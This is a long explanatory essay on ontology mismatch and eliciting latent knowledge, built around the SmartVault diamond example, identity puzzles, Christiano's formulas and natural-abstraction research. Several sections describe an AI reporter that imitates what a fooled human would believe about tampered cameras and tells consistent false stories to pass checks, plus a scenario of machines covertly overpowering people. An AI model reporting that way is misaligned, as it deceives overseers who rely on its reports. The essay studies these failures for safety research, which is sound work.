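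Someone can also steal an object by replacing its parts gradually. The encyclopedia describes two sandals of the same design, one new and one old, each consisting of a strap and a sole. Someone exchanges their straps and later their soles. If replacing one part always preserved identity, the sandal now made of new parts would be the old sandal refurbished. It is much more natural to say that someone has taken each sandal apart and reassembled it elsewhere. A thief could do the same with a diamond and its duplicate, exchanging atoms until he had the owner's whole stone in his bag, arranged as before. Exchanging the stones in a single step would be an ordinary swap. He could also do it in two halves, in a thousand pieces or atom by atom, and there is no obvious number of steps at which the exchange would stop being theft.

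The owner can block the chain of harmless replacements by comparing each stage with the original instead of the previous stage. Suppose she allows up to a tenth of the atoms to differ, and the machine replaces one per cent of the original atoms each day. Each day's stone is acceptable compared with the previous day's, but on the eleventh day it differs too much from the original. The rule gives a definite answer, but no fact about diamonds required her to set the limit at a tenth.

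### How people tell one thing from two

Children seem to follow objects along continuous paths before they learn to use kinds, such as "duck" and "ball", as well. In experiments that the psychologists Fei Xu and Susan Carey published in 1996, infants watched a toy come out from one side of a screen and go back, and then a different toy do the same on the other side. The experimenters removed the screen to reveal either one toy or two. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. Twelve-month-olds looked relatively longer when there was only one toy, which suggests that they had inferred two from the difference in kind. Ten-month-olds did so only if they had first seen both toys at once, in different places. Other researchers later found that younger infants could succeed with simpler displays, so the timing is disputed.

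Adults who share a kind concept, such as "boat", can still disagree about what counts as the same thing. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020) told people about John, who built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago. He has since replaced every plank and kept the old ones in his shed. Last month he used them to build a second boat to the original plans. Two friends want to borrow Drifter and disagree about which boat it is. The researchers translated the story from English into 17 languages and gave it to 2,722 people in 25 samples. They excluded 296 who wrongly answered a question about which boat had old planks.

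Of the remaining 2,426 people, 64 per cent chose the boat with the replaced planks. The figure was 82 per cent in Italy and 50 per cent in Mongolia. Among 56 members of the Nasa, an indigenous people of Colombia, 71 per cent chose the boat built from the original planks. So did 63 per cent of 38 Israeli Bedouins, but in a sample that small this could easily have been chance. Most participants also took a three-question test of whether they stop to check a tempting wrong answer. Among those who got all three right, 58 per cent chose the boat with replaced planks, compared with 76 per cent of those who got none right. People more inclined to reflect were therefore more evenly divided, whereas one would expect them to agree more if careful thought led everyone to the same answer.

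Participants were confident whichever boat they chose, with an average certainty of about 79 on a scale from 0 to 100. Rose and colleagues conclude that people have two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and give them different weights. Dranseika's *Two Ships of Theseus* reports an objection from *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues, 2020) that the data show sharp disagreement between people but don't show that any one person feels pulled both ways. The survey also offered no way to answer "both" or "neither". The 64 per cent figure may not carry over to a diamond, because people repair rowboats but don't maintain diamonds by replacing their carbon.

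Disagreement between people is enough to cause trouble for anyone collecting labels. Suppose a developer recruits 101 independent raters who divide as the whole sample did. The chance that the majority chooses the boat with the replaced planks is about 99.8 per cent. If the raters instead divide as the Nasa sample did, the majority is even more likely to choose the other boat. The two panels would give the developer clear but contradictory labels, even though every rater knew all the relevant facts.

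### What the state of the world settles

The two sides in the comments on ARC's report addressed slightly different questions. Mark Xu's example of a narrow question was whether a state of the world "really contains a diamond", while Steiner's objection was about "the same diamond". Xu's empirical claim holds up well for the question he asked, because there is a diamond on the pedestal on all five mornings, and a crystallographer could confirm it without knowing what happened during the night.

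It also works for the thefts that the vault exists to prevent. If the pedestal is empty, yesterday's diamond is not on it by any criterion. If a thief has swapped the stone, the duplicate fails both criteria that could plausibly decide numerical identity. Steiner's warning that human judgement is full of human ways of modelling the world is true of these cases too, but it doesn't change the answer, because every serious way of individuating diamonds gives the same one.

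The claim fails for the rebuilt diamond and for the two diamonds whose atoms are replaced, where the owner knows the path of every atom and the criteria still conflict. A few philosophers still think there is a right answer. Brian Smart held that the existing rules of identity clearly favour the repaired ship. Theodore Scaltsas thought that people's intuitions are blunt here because such conflicts rarely arise in everyday life. The survey results fit Scaltsas's view better on the lack of a common rule, although the participants did not feel that their intuitions were blunt.

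Steiner is therefore right that the choice between criteria is not "out there in the diamond". The owner decides whether "same" means connected to yesterday's stone by a continuous path or made of the same atoms. But whether the stone meets either criterion depends on what happened in the vault, and she can be wrong about that.

She might choose according to her purpose. If her grandmother wore the diamond, she may care about its history and want unbroken existence. An insurer who has promised to replace a lost stone needs only one of the same weight, colour and clarity. A physicist who wants to repeat an isotope measurement on the diamond needs the same atoms. All three can say "the same diamond" without being confused. Purpose may also have affected people's answers about John's rowboat. Rose and colleagues acknowledge a reviewer's point that the friends' wish to take Drifter out could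 have had this effect.

Sometimes we can serve the purpose without deciding about identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in puzzles about persons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this idea to ships, saying that the owner of the original ship would be entitled to both the repaired ship and the reassembled one. The SmartVault's owner can likewise claim both stones, so a thief who takes the one made from her diamond's old atoms has robbed her, whichever stone counts as the diamond.

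A realist can add that vague borders do not make the clear cases depend on the rater. Nobody can name the day a boy becomes a man, but whether a five-year-old is a man isn't a matter of opinion. Likewise, we can be unsure how many atoms a diamond can lose and still be a diamond without being unsure whether there is a diamond on an empty pedestal.

Some realists go further and deny that identity itself can be vague. The British philosopher Gareth Evans argued that if it is vague whether x is y, then y has a property that x lacks, that of being vaguely identical to x, because it is not vague whether x is x. By Leibniz's Law, x and y are therefore two things. According to the encyclopedia, this shows at most that vaguely identical things are distinct, not that no such things exist. Wiggins also holds that identity is determinate and all or nothing. On such a view, any vagueness must come from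 the words, because our use of "the diamond" has never been precise enough to pick out just one of the things that coincided until the machine started work.

The realist reply works for the clear cases, but a developer still has to tell which cases are clear. The raters' confidence, which ARC's training proposal relied on, would not be enough, because people who read about John's rowboat were equally confident whichever answer they gave. A developer who asked several raters about each case would at least see the disagreement. With one rater per case, the training data would contain a confident answer and no sign that another rater would have given the opposite one.

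## What goes wrong when an AI and its rater divide the world differently?

In the examples so far, the SmartVault's owner and her AI have both had the concept of a diamond, even when nobody could say exactly what counted as one. But an AI that forms its own world-model from data may have nothing in that model that clearly corresponds to "diamond". Such an ontology mismatch can cause problems with an AI's goals as well as its answers.

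### When a better theory has no place for the goal

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) explains how an agent can lose its goal by learning more about the world. Suppose programmers teach an agent classical physics and tell it to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. They define the goal in terms of the motion of atoms, which determines temperature in classical physics. The agent later switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined. Its new world-model may not include atoms, in which case the goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent must resolve it before it can make any plans.

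The programmers could avoid the crisis by writing the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same kind of thing whatever physics the agent believes in. De Blanc rejected this because the programmers care about the region itself. A reading is only a proxy for the region's temperature, and the agent might learn to manipulate it.

He proposed translating each state of the new model into the old one and then applying the old goal. If U gives every old state a score and φ takes new states to old ones, the score of a new state s is U(φ(s)). A computer searches for φ and a second map in the opposite direction, choosing the pair that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of actions and sensor readings.

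De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, which preserved the goal, and divided the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third squares. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given the middle square a score of about 0.5, although nothing about the corridor makes standing there a partial success. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it needed too much computation for large models.

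Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal has a seemingly exact measure, the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the AI's programmers might be wrong about what carbon ultimately is. Even if they are right, they might not know how to find carbon in the AI's world-model.

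Programmers who knew only the physics of 1900 might build an AI to make diamonds that can consider only universes of indivisible atoms. Suppose its experiments then reveal nuclear and quantum effects. The simplest explanation available to the AI is that it lives in an atomic universe containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the AI's camera shows. The AI would try to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer and ignore the carbon around it.

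A sensible agent would instead decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital reports no known formula that would produce this behaviour, though de Blanc's map is a candidate for very small models. The agent would also face new questions. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so the agent must decide whether it counts. Arbital compares this with asking how much to care about chimpanzees once we think of a person as a collection of brain regions and abilities, some of which chimpanzees have. Knowing every fact about neutrons or brains would not settle such questions, because redrawing the concept also means deciding what to value.

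One commenter on the Arbital page objected that the problem came from the choice of example, since nobody would write a realistic AI's goals directly into a model of physics. The commenter argued that the AI would learn from experience what words refer to, and would adjust its understanding of "programmer" or "diamond" as its physics changed. This is a fair criticism of hand-written goals, but the AI would still have to learn which parts of its world-model a word refers to, using examples labelled by people who see only part of what it models.

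### Two formulas for an answer

Christiano put this learning problem into symbols earlier in 2021, before the report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). He gave the rater a world-model with four parts:

- S is the set of possible histories of the world as she pictures them, for example where each solid object is at each moment.
- P says how probable she considers each history before she has observed anything.
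- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O says which observation each history would produce.

The AI has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and rule O′, but shares Ω, because both of them watch the same video. A function called Answer takes a question and a set of probabilities over the rater's histories, and gives a reply in ordinary language. When an ideal rater sees a video ω, she keeps only the histories that would have produced it, adjusts their probabilities and answers the question q:

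HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

An AI that computes this is using human simulation. For direct translation it also needs a function c, which takes each history in its own model to the corresponding history in the rater's. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the AI's model records what is at every point in space, while the rater thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. Here c is simple, since it only has to check which of those places contains the diamond's coordinates. The AI first works out what has probably happened and then translates:

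IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

Human simulation also connects the two models, but only through the video. It translates each of the AI's histories into what the rater would infer from the video that history would produce. Any two histories that look the same on camera therefore get the same translation, however different they are.

Suppose that only two histories could produce a particular image. Either the scene is genuine and the diamond is there, or someone has taken it and tampered with the camera. Before seeing the image, the rater thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of tampering. The AI has modelled what the plan does to the camera's wiring and puts the chance at 90 per cent. Both histories are certain to produce this image, so seeing it should not change either estimate. By Bayes' rule, the rater's probability that the diamond is present is

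(0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1) = 0.99,

and the same calculation with the AI's figures gives 0.10. Human simulation reports that the diamond is present with 99 per cent confidence, and direct translation with 10 per cent. The AI could compute either answer. The rater has also reasoned perfectly, since Christiano's formula leaves out carelessness and fatigue, so better-trained raters would give the same 99 per cent.

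A second camera helps only if it sometimes catches what the first one misses. Suppose it would expose half of all tampering. If it shows nothing wrong, the rater's confidence rises to about 99.5 per cent and the AI's to about 18 per cent. If the thief leaves a torn screen in view, which no genuine scene would contain, both methods report the tampering, so training on such obvious cases cannot distinguish between them.

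In this example, the rater and the AI consider the same two histories and disagree only about how likely each is, so c pairs the AI's genuine history with the rater's genuine history, and does the same for the tampered one. When their ontologies also differ, the AI's estimate may be just as accurate, but c is much harder to find.

### Why the wrong answer may be easier to learn

If two reporters fit the training answers equally well, training may produce the simpler one. Direct translation looks simpler at first because it needs something like a dictionary showing how each human concept appears in the AI's model, whereas human simulation needs the rater's whole world-model and a way of drawing conclusions from it. Developers might therefore get an honest reporter by penalising complexity.

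Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample. The size of a human simulator depends on the rater's world-model, which stays fixed while the AI's grows, but the dictionary has to cover the AI's world-model. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. If the AI represents the room as solid objects, the translation is short. If it represents the room as molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer between its concepts and the rater's can make the translation longer. For a large enough AI model, simulating the rater takes a shorter description than translating does.

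In his earlier argument, Christiano compared in more detail how much computation the two searches would take. An AI that already predicts the world well could find the rater's world-model with fairly little computation, by searching for a simple model that makes similar predictions in ordinary situations. People may have arrived at their own world-models in much the same way. He saw no similar shortcut for finding c, though he called the argument shaky and did not think that human minds really work as his formula describes.

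Developers could penalise computation instead. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a translator can look this up, while a simulator has to reconstruct from the video what a person would believe. But searching ten trillion variables could be slow too, and the simulator might not need to reason much about the rater in the training cases. Christiano and colleagues found this approach more promising than the complexity penalty and left it as an open question.

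A variant penalises reporters for relying on results that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that later rips. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator must wait until the end of the predicted video to learn whether the rip will reveal the theft. But a thief might instead rig the camera to always show a diamond, then steal the real one only if nobody can detect the theft. In that case, it is clear what people will believe before it is clear whether the diamond will stay, so a reporter can answer sooner by predicting the belief.

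Inconsistent answers in similar situations may also be a sign of human simulation. If the camera turned slightly to the left, the edge of the screen might come into view. The simulator's answer would then jump from "present" to "stolen", while an honest reporter would say "stolen" both times. Developers could penalise such jumps, but a dishonest reporter might learn to tell a false story that stayed consistent under every check a person could apply. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some such strategy always exists, but thought that for some checks, finding it might take more computation than answering honestly.

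### What a correct translation leaves out

Even a perfect c loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the rater's does not, the rater can learn from c that Alice is sick but not which bacteria are in her lungs. If Alice has a few unusual bacteria that will never make her ill, c still has to classify her as either sick or not sick. Christiano thought it would be better for the AI to mention this complication, but he did not think safety required it.

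His more worrying example was a plan that fills the world with tiny machines for which people have no concept. When the early part of the plan is translated into human terms, people appear to be in control, but the machines could easily overpower them, and computers built from the machines are determining what happens next. If people asked the AI whether they were in control, it could translate its whole picture of the world correctly and still say yes.

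Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably tolerable, mainly because he thought events people cannot understand matter only if they have consequences people do understand. Suppose the machines nudge seemingly random events in people's brains so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. Without explaining the machines, the AI could report that these events were consistently pushing people towards paperclips, and people would know not to trust the resulting decisions.

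An AI might know about the tiny machines without knowing what they will have done in thirty years. Christiano answered that if the AI is causing such harm, or can prevent it, it must be reasoning in some way about the long-term effects. Developers could then try to get it to report its conclusions in human terms. If computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI still has to simulate their computation or understand why that computation has the effects it does. Getting honest conclusions might remain difficult, but the difficulty would no longer come from mismatched concepts.

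He held this view tentatively, and only on the assumption that people otherwise keep pace with their AI systems. It also requires the AI to report a pattern that no single event reveals, which is more than the ELK report expected of its own methods.

A translation can also be faithful to a mistaken concept. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks the AI whether miasma was present. The AI should say yes, because something real is causing the pattern that these people explain by miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say no, even though the same people would have fallen ill. Christiano and colleagues would not treat a wrong answer here as a serious counterexample, because the concept of miasma is too loose to support unambiguous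 statements. Still, direct translation would give these people a "yes" that helps them tell an outbreak from a poisoning but also confirms a false theory of disease.

### Better labels, better science and a better model

Christiano and colleagues also tried to give the reporter better training answers. In the original plan, people label footage they have only watched, so a human simulator gets every label right. Suppose instead that a person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the footage herself. She might know of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software and exploit one that an observer doesn't think to check. A reporter that imitates the observer will then miss tampering that the operator has labelled.

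A dishonest reporter can still do well on these labels by imitating an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It will fail only when an attack uses something that no human understands. For example, the AI might exploit a property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The operator could have produced a training example of that attack only by accident.

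AI assistants could help people learn about the transistors. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that developers could train honest assistants to propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. The operator could then stage more sophisticated attacks and label them correctly. But ARC wanted a method that added little to the computation needed to train the AI, and human-style science might be much less efficient than gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical adjustment developers use to train neural networks. For example, predicting how a protein folds may take far less computation than explaining why it folds that way. The assistants might therefore use up all the available computation before people understood everything the AI had learned, and a reporter that imitated these better-informed people would still miss the attacks they didn't understand.

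If gradient descent learns faster than scientists do, people could adopt what it finds. In a proposal called imitative generalization, a computer searches for the change to people's model of the world that would let them, with AI help, make the best predictions. Ideally, people would gain an accurate theory of transistors while keeping their ordinary concepts of diamonds and robbers. They could then label even the attacks that scientists had failed to uncover.

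The most predictive model may not keep those concepts. It may contain no "diamond" or "robber", or it may keep the labels but change what they stand for, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted the model could predict every pixel of the footage without knowing how to use it to tell whether the diamond was still there. ARC's attempts to improve the training answers stopped at this counterexample.

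Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving the code that runs our universe from aliens who simulate it. Working out that code by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. If people had the code and could watch it produce scenes from everyday life, they might find in a few years which parts correspond to familiar things, and the match might seem obvious in hindsight. But the researchers could not describe a general way for people to recognise the right match in whatever model they received. A search for a reporter that agreed with people on easy cases could again turn up a human simulator.

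The counterexample describes only a possibility. ARC's researchers did not expect AI systems to think in terms of vibrating strings instead of tables and chairs. They worried more about messy mismatches, in which an AI's way of thinking is neither more detailed nor more abstract than a person's and may have no short description. They were unsure whether finding the right match between the two made up 50 per cent or only 5 per cent of what remained to be solved in ELK. The size of the problem depends largely on how often AI systems come to share human categories without being made to.

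### Letting the reporter answer "ambiguous"

Some researchers responded to ARC by asking what would follow if someone found a method for training honest reporters. They assumed the method would guarantee a reporter that never answered yes when the truth was no, and that correctly answered yes in at least one case outside the "easy set" that people could label. Developers could add that case to their training data, train another predictor and reporter, gain another case, and repeat. If the process never got stuck, a limited set of labels about plain matters of fact would eventually yield the right answer in every case.

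The researchers found this hard to believe, because people often adjust their concepts when faced with strange cases, in ways that depend on what they want. Turning a diamond or a dog around harms neither. If a machine rebuilt each as its own mirror image, molecule by molecule, the diamond would be as good as before, but the dog would seem healthy and then starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. A reporter that has learned the word "healthy" from ordinary dogs would need information about what people want for a dog to recognize that this change matters and the turn does not. The labels contained no such information, so the researchers suspected that no method could offer both guarantees, though they did not manage to prove it.

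The repeated training is the weakest part of the argument. Relabelling cases with a reporter's own answers adds no information, so anything learned this way was already implied by the original labels and the method's assumptions. Training can also keep making progress forever without reaching the hard cases. A program that classifies essays could improve in each round by learning to ignore one more blank space at the end, and never learn anything about the essays it couldn't classify. Small errors would also accumulate over the rounds, as they could along ARC's chain of future selves.

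Another reply is that not every case has a true answer. A reporter could answer the easy cases and some hard ones that have clear answers, and label the rest "ambiguous", including a diamond that a machine has taken apart and rebuilt. An AI trying to protect the diamond could then choose a plan for which the answer is clearly yes. This makes the reporter's task much easier, since the AI needs only one good plan.

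The reporter would still have to recognise which cases are ambiguous, and the person who proposed this reply conceded that there might be no way to test whether it can. This is difficult even with the mirror-image dog. To be safe, a reporter could call all mirror images ambiguous, but it would then reject harmless plans for diamonds, and developers would still have to anticipate every other kind of change that might matter.

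Allowing the extra answer "ambiguous" also does not help reveal hidden thefts. A human simulator would learn to give that answer whenever a rater would find the scene puzzling. Perfect tampering would not puzzle her, so the simulator would still report, with 99 per cent confidence, that the diamond was present. An honest reporter should not call that case ambiguous either, because the question of whether the thief has taken the diamond has a definite answer, to which the AI assigns a probability of 90 per cent.

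### A mismatch or a bias?

When the owner gives full marks to footage from a hacked camera, the fault can be described in two ways. One is that she correctly rates the world as she pictures it, and the AI has failed to translate between her picture and its own. The other is that she cares about the actual diamond, but her judgement is biased towards believing what she sees on a screen.

Both descriptions can fit all her ratings. Let U say how much she wants each history in her own world-model, and let d stand for the way she turns her wants into ratings, mistakes included, so that her ratings are d(U). Now restate her wants in the AI's terms by giving each of the AI's histories the score of its translation, U′(s′) = U(c(s′)). Let d′ be a process that converts U′ back into her terms and then rates as she does. It follows that

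d′(U′) = d(U).

Ratings alone cannot show what a rater wants, because the same ratings fit at least three explanations. She may have wants about her own picture of the world. She may instead have wants about the AI's picture and express them in a distorted way. Or she may want whatever she rates highly, including hacked footage.

Someone who sees the problem as bias will study raters and look for conditions in which they judge well, while someone who sees it as a mismatch will look for the translation c. In practice, each needs some of the other's results. To correct for the owner's trust in hacked cameras, a developer has to know which of the AI's histories involve a hacked camera, and that is already part of c. A developer who tries to learn c from the owner's labels has to know which labels are mistaken, or the learned translation will include the mistakes.

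Telling the owner more can sometimes show whether she was mistaken about what happened, which her ratings alone cannot show. If she sees the cut wires and withdraws her rating, she was wrong about the vault. If she learns that a machine has replaced the diamond's atoms and still calls it the same diamond, she has made no mistake about what happened. But someone has to describe the situation in terms she understands, and if the only model that predicts the footage has no counterpart for "diamond", nobody can do that until they have found at least part of c.

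## Do different minds arrive at the same categories?

The search for c would be much easier if an AI that learned to predict the world developed roughly the same categories as people on its own. A few labels on ordinary cases might then be enough to identify "diamond" in the AI's world-model, because little else in it would fit those labels. Human judgement would also be a safer standard, since its categories would depend more on the world than on human habits.

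### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The strongest case for expecting different minds to arrive at the same categories is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth (2021) set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It holds that very little of the information in most systems matters to anything far away. For example, someone who wants to know when a sled will reach the bottom of a hill needs its position and speed, but not the position of each molecule. According to Wentworth, such summaries of the relevant information are the objects and concepts people ordinarily think with, and a wide variety of minds would learn to use roughly the same ones. He hoped to test this with an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in an environment and write them down in a standard form.

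Everyday language gives some support to the hypothesis that different minds arrive at the same categories. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies must therefore have done nearly all the narrowing down of the word's possible meanings before they heard it. But babies have human brains, like the adults who teach them, so a very different learner might narrow the meanings down differently.

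The idea has a precursor in metaphysics. In 1983, David Lewis argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Even a random collection of things shares the property of belonging to that collection. But Lewis thought that few such properties mark real similarities, and that physics aims to list the most natural ones, such as mass and charge. This helped him explain how words get definite meanings. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green". On Lewis's account, people who say "green" mean green rather than grue partly because green is the more natural property.

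An AI that favoured natural properties would also learn "green" from those emeralds. It might still learn human simulation instead of direct translation, because what people believe about a diamond is not a contrived property like "grue". The owner's belief affects what she tells her insurer and whether she calls the police, so keeping track of it would help any AI predict her behaviour.

### What the theorem guarantees

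Wentworth and Lorell made part of the hypothesis precise. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. If the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural when it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone reveals Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

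Suppose a room is equally likely to be at 18 or 20 degrees, and someone takes 200 thermometer readings, each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 2 degrees. The temperature satisfies mediation because, to someone who knows it, one reading gives no information about another. It does not satisfy redundancy for single readings, since a guess based on one reading would be wrong 31 per cent of the time. But if we divide the readings into two batches of 100, the average of each batch has a typical error of 0.2 degrees, and a guess based on either average would be wrong about once in 3.5 million times. The temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent over the two batches.

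The average of the first batch is not a natural latent, because it includes chance errors that the second batch cannot reveal. Almost any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle reveals the bicycle's colour, but the colour is not a natural latent either, because it may not explain everything the patches share, such as the lighting.

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who may have completely different latents. It makes three assumptions:

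- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
- They agree on dividing the observations into those two parts.
- Each agent's latent satisfies mediation, so it explains everything that the parts have in common.

If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out hers. Each part reveals Alice's latent, so it is information the parts share, and Bob's latent has to account for everything they share. Bob might describe the room as a vast number of moving molecules, but his description would still determine the temperature.

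Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if Alice's is a natural latent. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, since the parts are independent once X₁ is fixed. If X₁ does not reveal Alice's latent, the guarantee fails.

The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. We can measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by ε_med and redundancy by ε_red, Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin that could have any bias. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches usually agree, and the redundancy error is about 0.058 bits. Mediation holds exactly, so the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

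This way of thinking fits the earlier distinction between "a diamond" and "the same diamond". Any fragment of the stone on the pedestal shows the crystal structure of diamond, so "diamond" is a good candidate for a natural latent over the stone's parts. "The same diamond" is a poor candidate, because no fragment shows whether a machine has replaced the atoms.

The theorem gives the SmartVault's owner less help with hidden thefts. If a thief has tampered with both of her cameras, neither recording shows whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence isn't a natural latent over the two recordings. She could include other observations, such as what a person would find by walking up to the pedestal. But the theorem assumes that the owner and the AI make the same predictions. Because they disagree about how likely tampering is, they would predict very different results from that visit.

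The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. That translation might be too long for anyone to write down, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### Objections to the programme

*Natural Abstractions*, a long review on LessWrong, restated the programme's main claims, supplied formal proofs and criticised its progress. One complaint was that the early theorems held only for infinitely large systems. Wentworth agreed and later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorem answers much of this complaint because it applies to finite systems and has explicit error bounds.

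The review also objected that what counts as an abstraction depends on how someone divides the world into variables. Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one division, because things mostly affect what is near them, and that nobody would choose variables that mixed distant patches of space. One of the critics answered that physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, so each variable depends on all the particles. *Natural Latents* does not resolve this disagreement, because it assumes that the two agents already agree on a division.

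Nearly two years after Wentworth announced the project, the reviewers also could find no major empirical test of his claim, though he had called it an empirical one. He had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks, but said he was more interested in finding the right theory than in convincing others with results. The 2025 paper likewise gives proofs and worked examples, and states that a natural latent does not always exist.

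Some readers of the original post doubted that human concepts are natural in this sense. The concept of a tree may depend mostly on trees, but the concept of justice probably also depends on human instincts and history. The concept of ownership has changed to suit people's purposes. American law gave landowners control of all the space above their land until aeroplanes made that rule inconvenient, and measuring the air could not have shown where their property ended.

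Wentworth accepted that people's needs affect which abstractions they use. For example, islanders near the equator may never need a concept of snow. But he claimed that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive notion of snow will not have notions that differ only slightly. The two criteria that people applied to John's rowboat partly fit this claim, but people used the phrase "the same boat" for both.

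Adopting a better theory can also cause problems, as when de Blanc's agent switched to quantum physics and lost track of its goal. In a published dialogue with Alfred Harwood, Daniel C, who works on identifying the concepts in an AI's world-model, thought that people's concept of a strawberry mostly stays the same when they learn about the particles inside it. Harwood replied that modern physics has a completely different ontology, and that people who move a chair keep their old intuitions only as an approximation that takes less effort. Daniel C accepted both descriptions, but thought that researchers should look for the information that old and new theories share. If someone's concept of a chair doesn't depend on whether chairs consist of atoms or quantum fields, they can use it to make the same predictions in either case. This would be enough for most questions a rater must answer about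 chairs, but it would not settle new questions, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon when making diamonds.

### Evidence from neural networks

Researchers have tested a related idea on AI models. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. It suggests that the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

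Two networks' lists may have different lengths, so researchers compare how each network arranges a set of inputs. One common measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, a researcher finds the ten other photographs that the picture network represents most similarly. She then finds the ten other captions that the text network represents most similarly to the dog photograph's caption. If four of those captions belong to the ten photographs, the score for that pair is 0.4. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs and gives a score between 0 and 1.

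In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that such scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks, which use longer lists of numbers, get higher CKA scores by chance. The chance level for neighbour overlap is only about 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, whatever the width. Deeper networks also have an advantage, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of a high score.

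To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the best match each time. They counted only similarity above what this shuffling would normally produce. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of picture and text networks, using 1,024 images with matching text. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the text network's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that more capable networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but found no such agreement about the distances between them.

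The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that adjusting the best match over all layers can remove the trend in CKA, and that it is still an open question whether networks converge in their overall arrangement of inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

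Researchers also disagree about why networks become similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports a similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Training had made the models less alike, and much of their similarity seemed to come from their shared design. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their inputs, especially on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Shared design is a weaker explanation for the agreement between picture and text networks, because they receive different inputs.

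*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what representations converge towards. They may be converging on the human record of the world, since the picture and text networks in these studies learned from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write. Such systems are therefore more likely to learn categories familiar to their raters, but we can infer much less about a system that learns from other data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations, and suggests studying how a system uses its representations in particular tasks.

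The evidence also comes mainly from still pictures and text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly studied whether models converge when they predict the effects of actions, as the SmartVault's predictor does.

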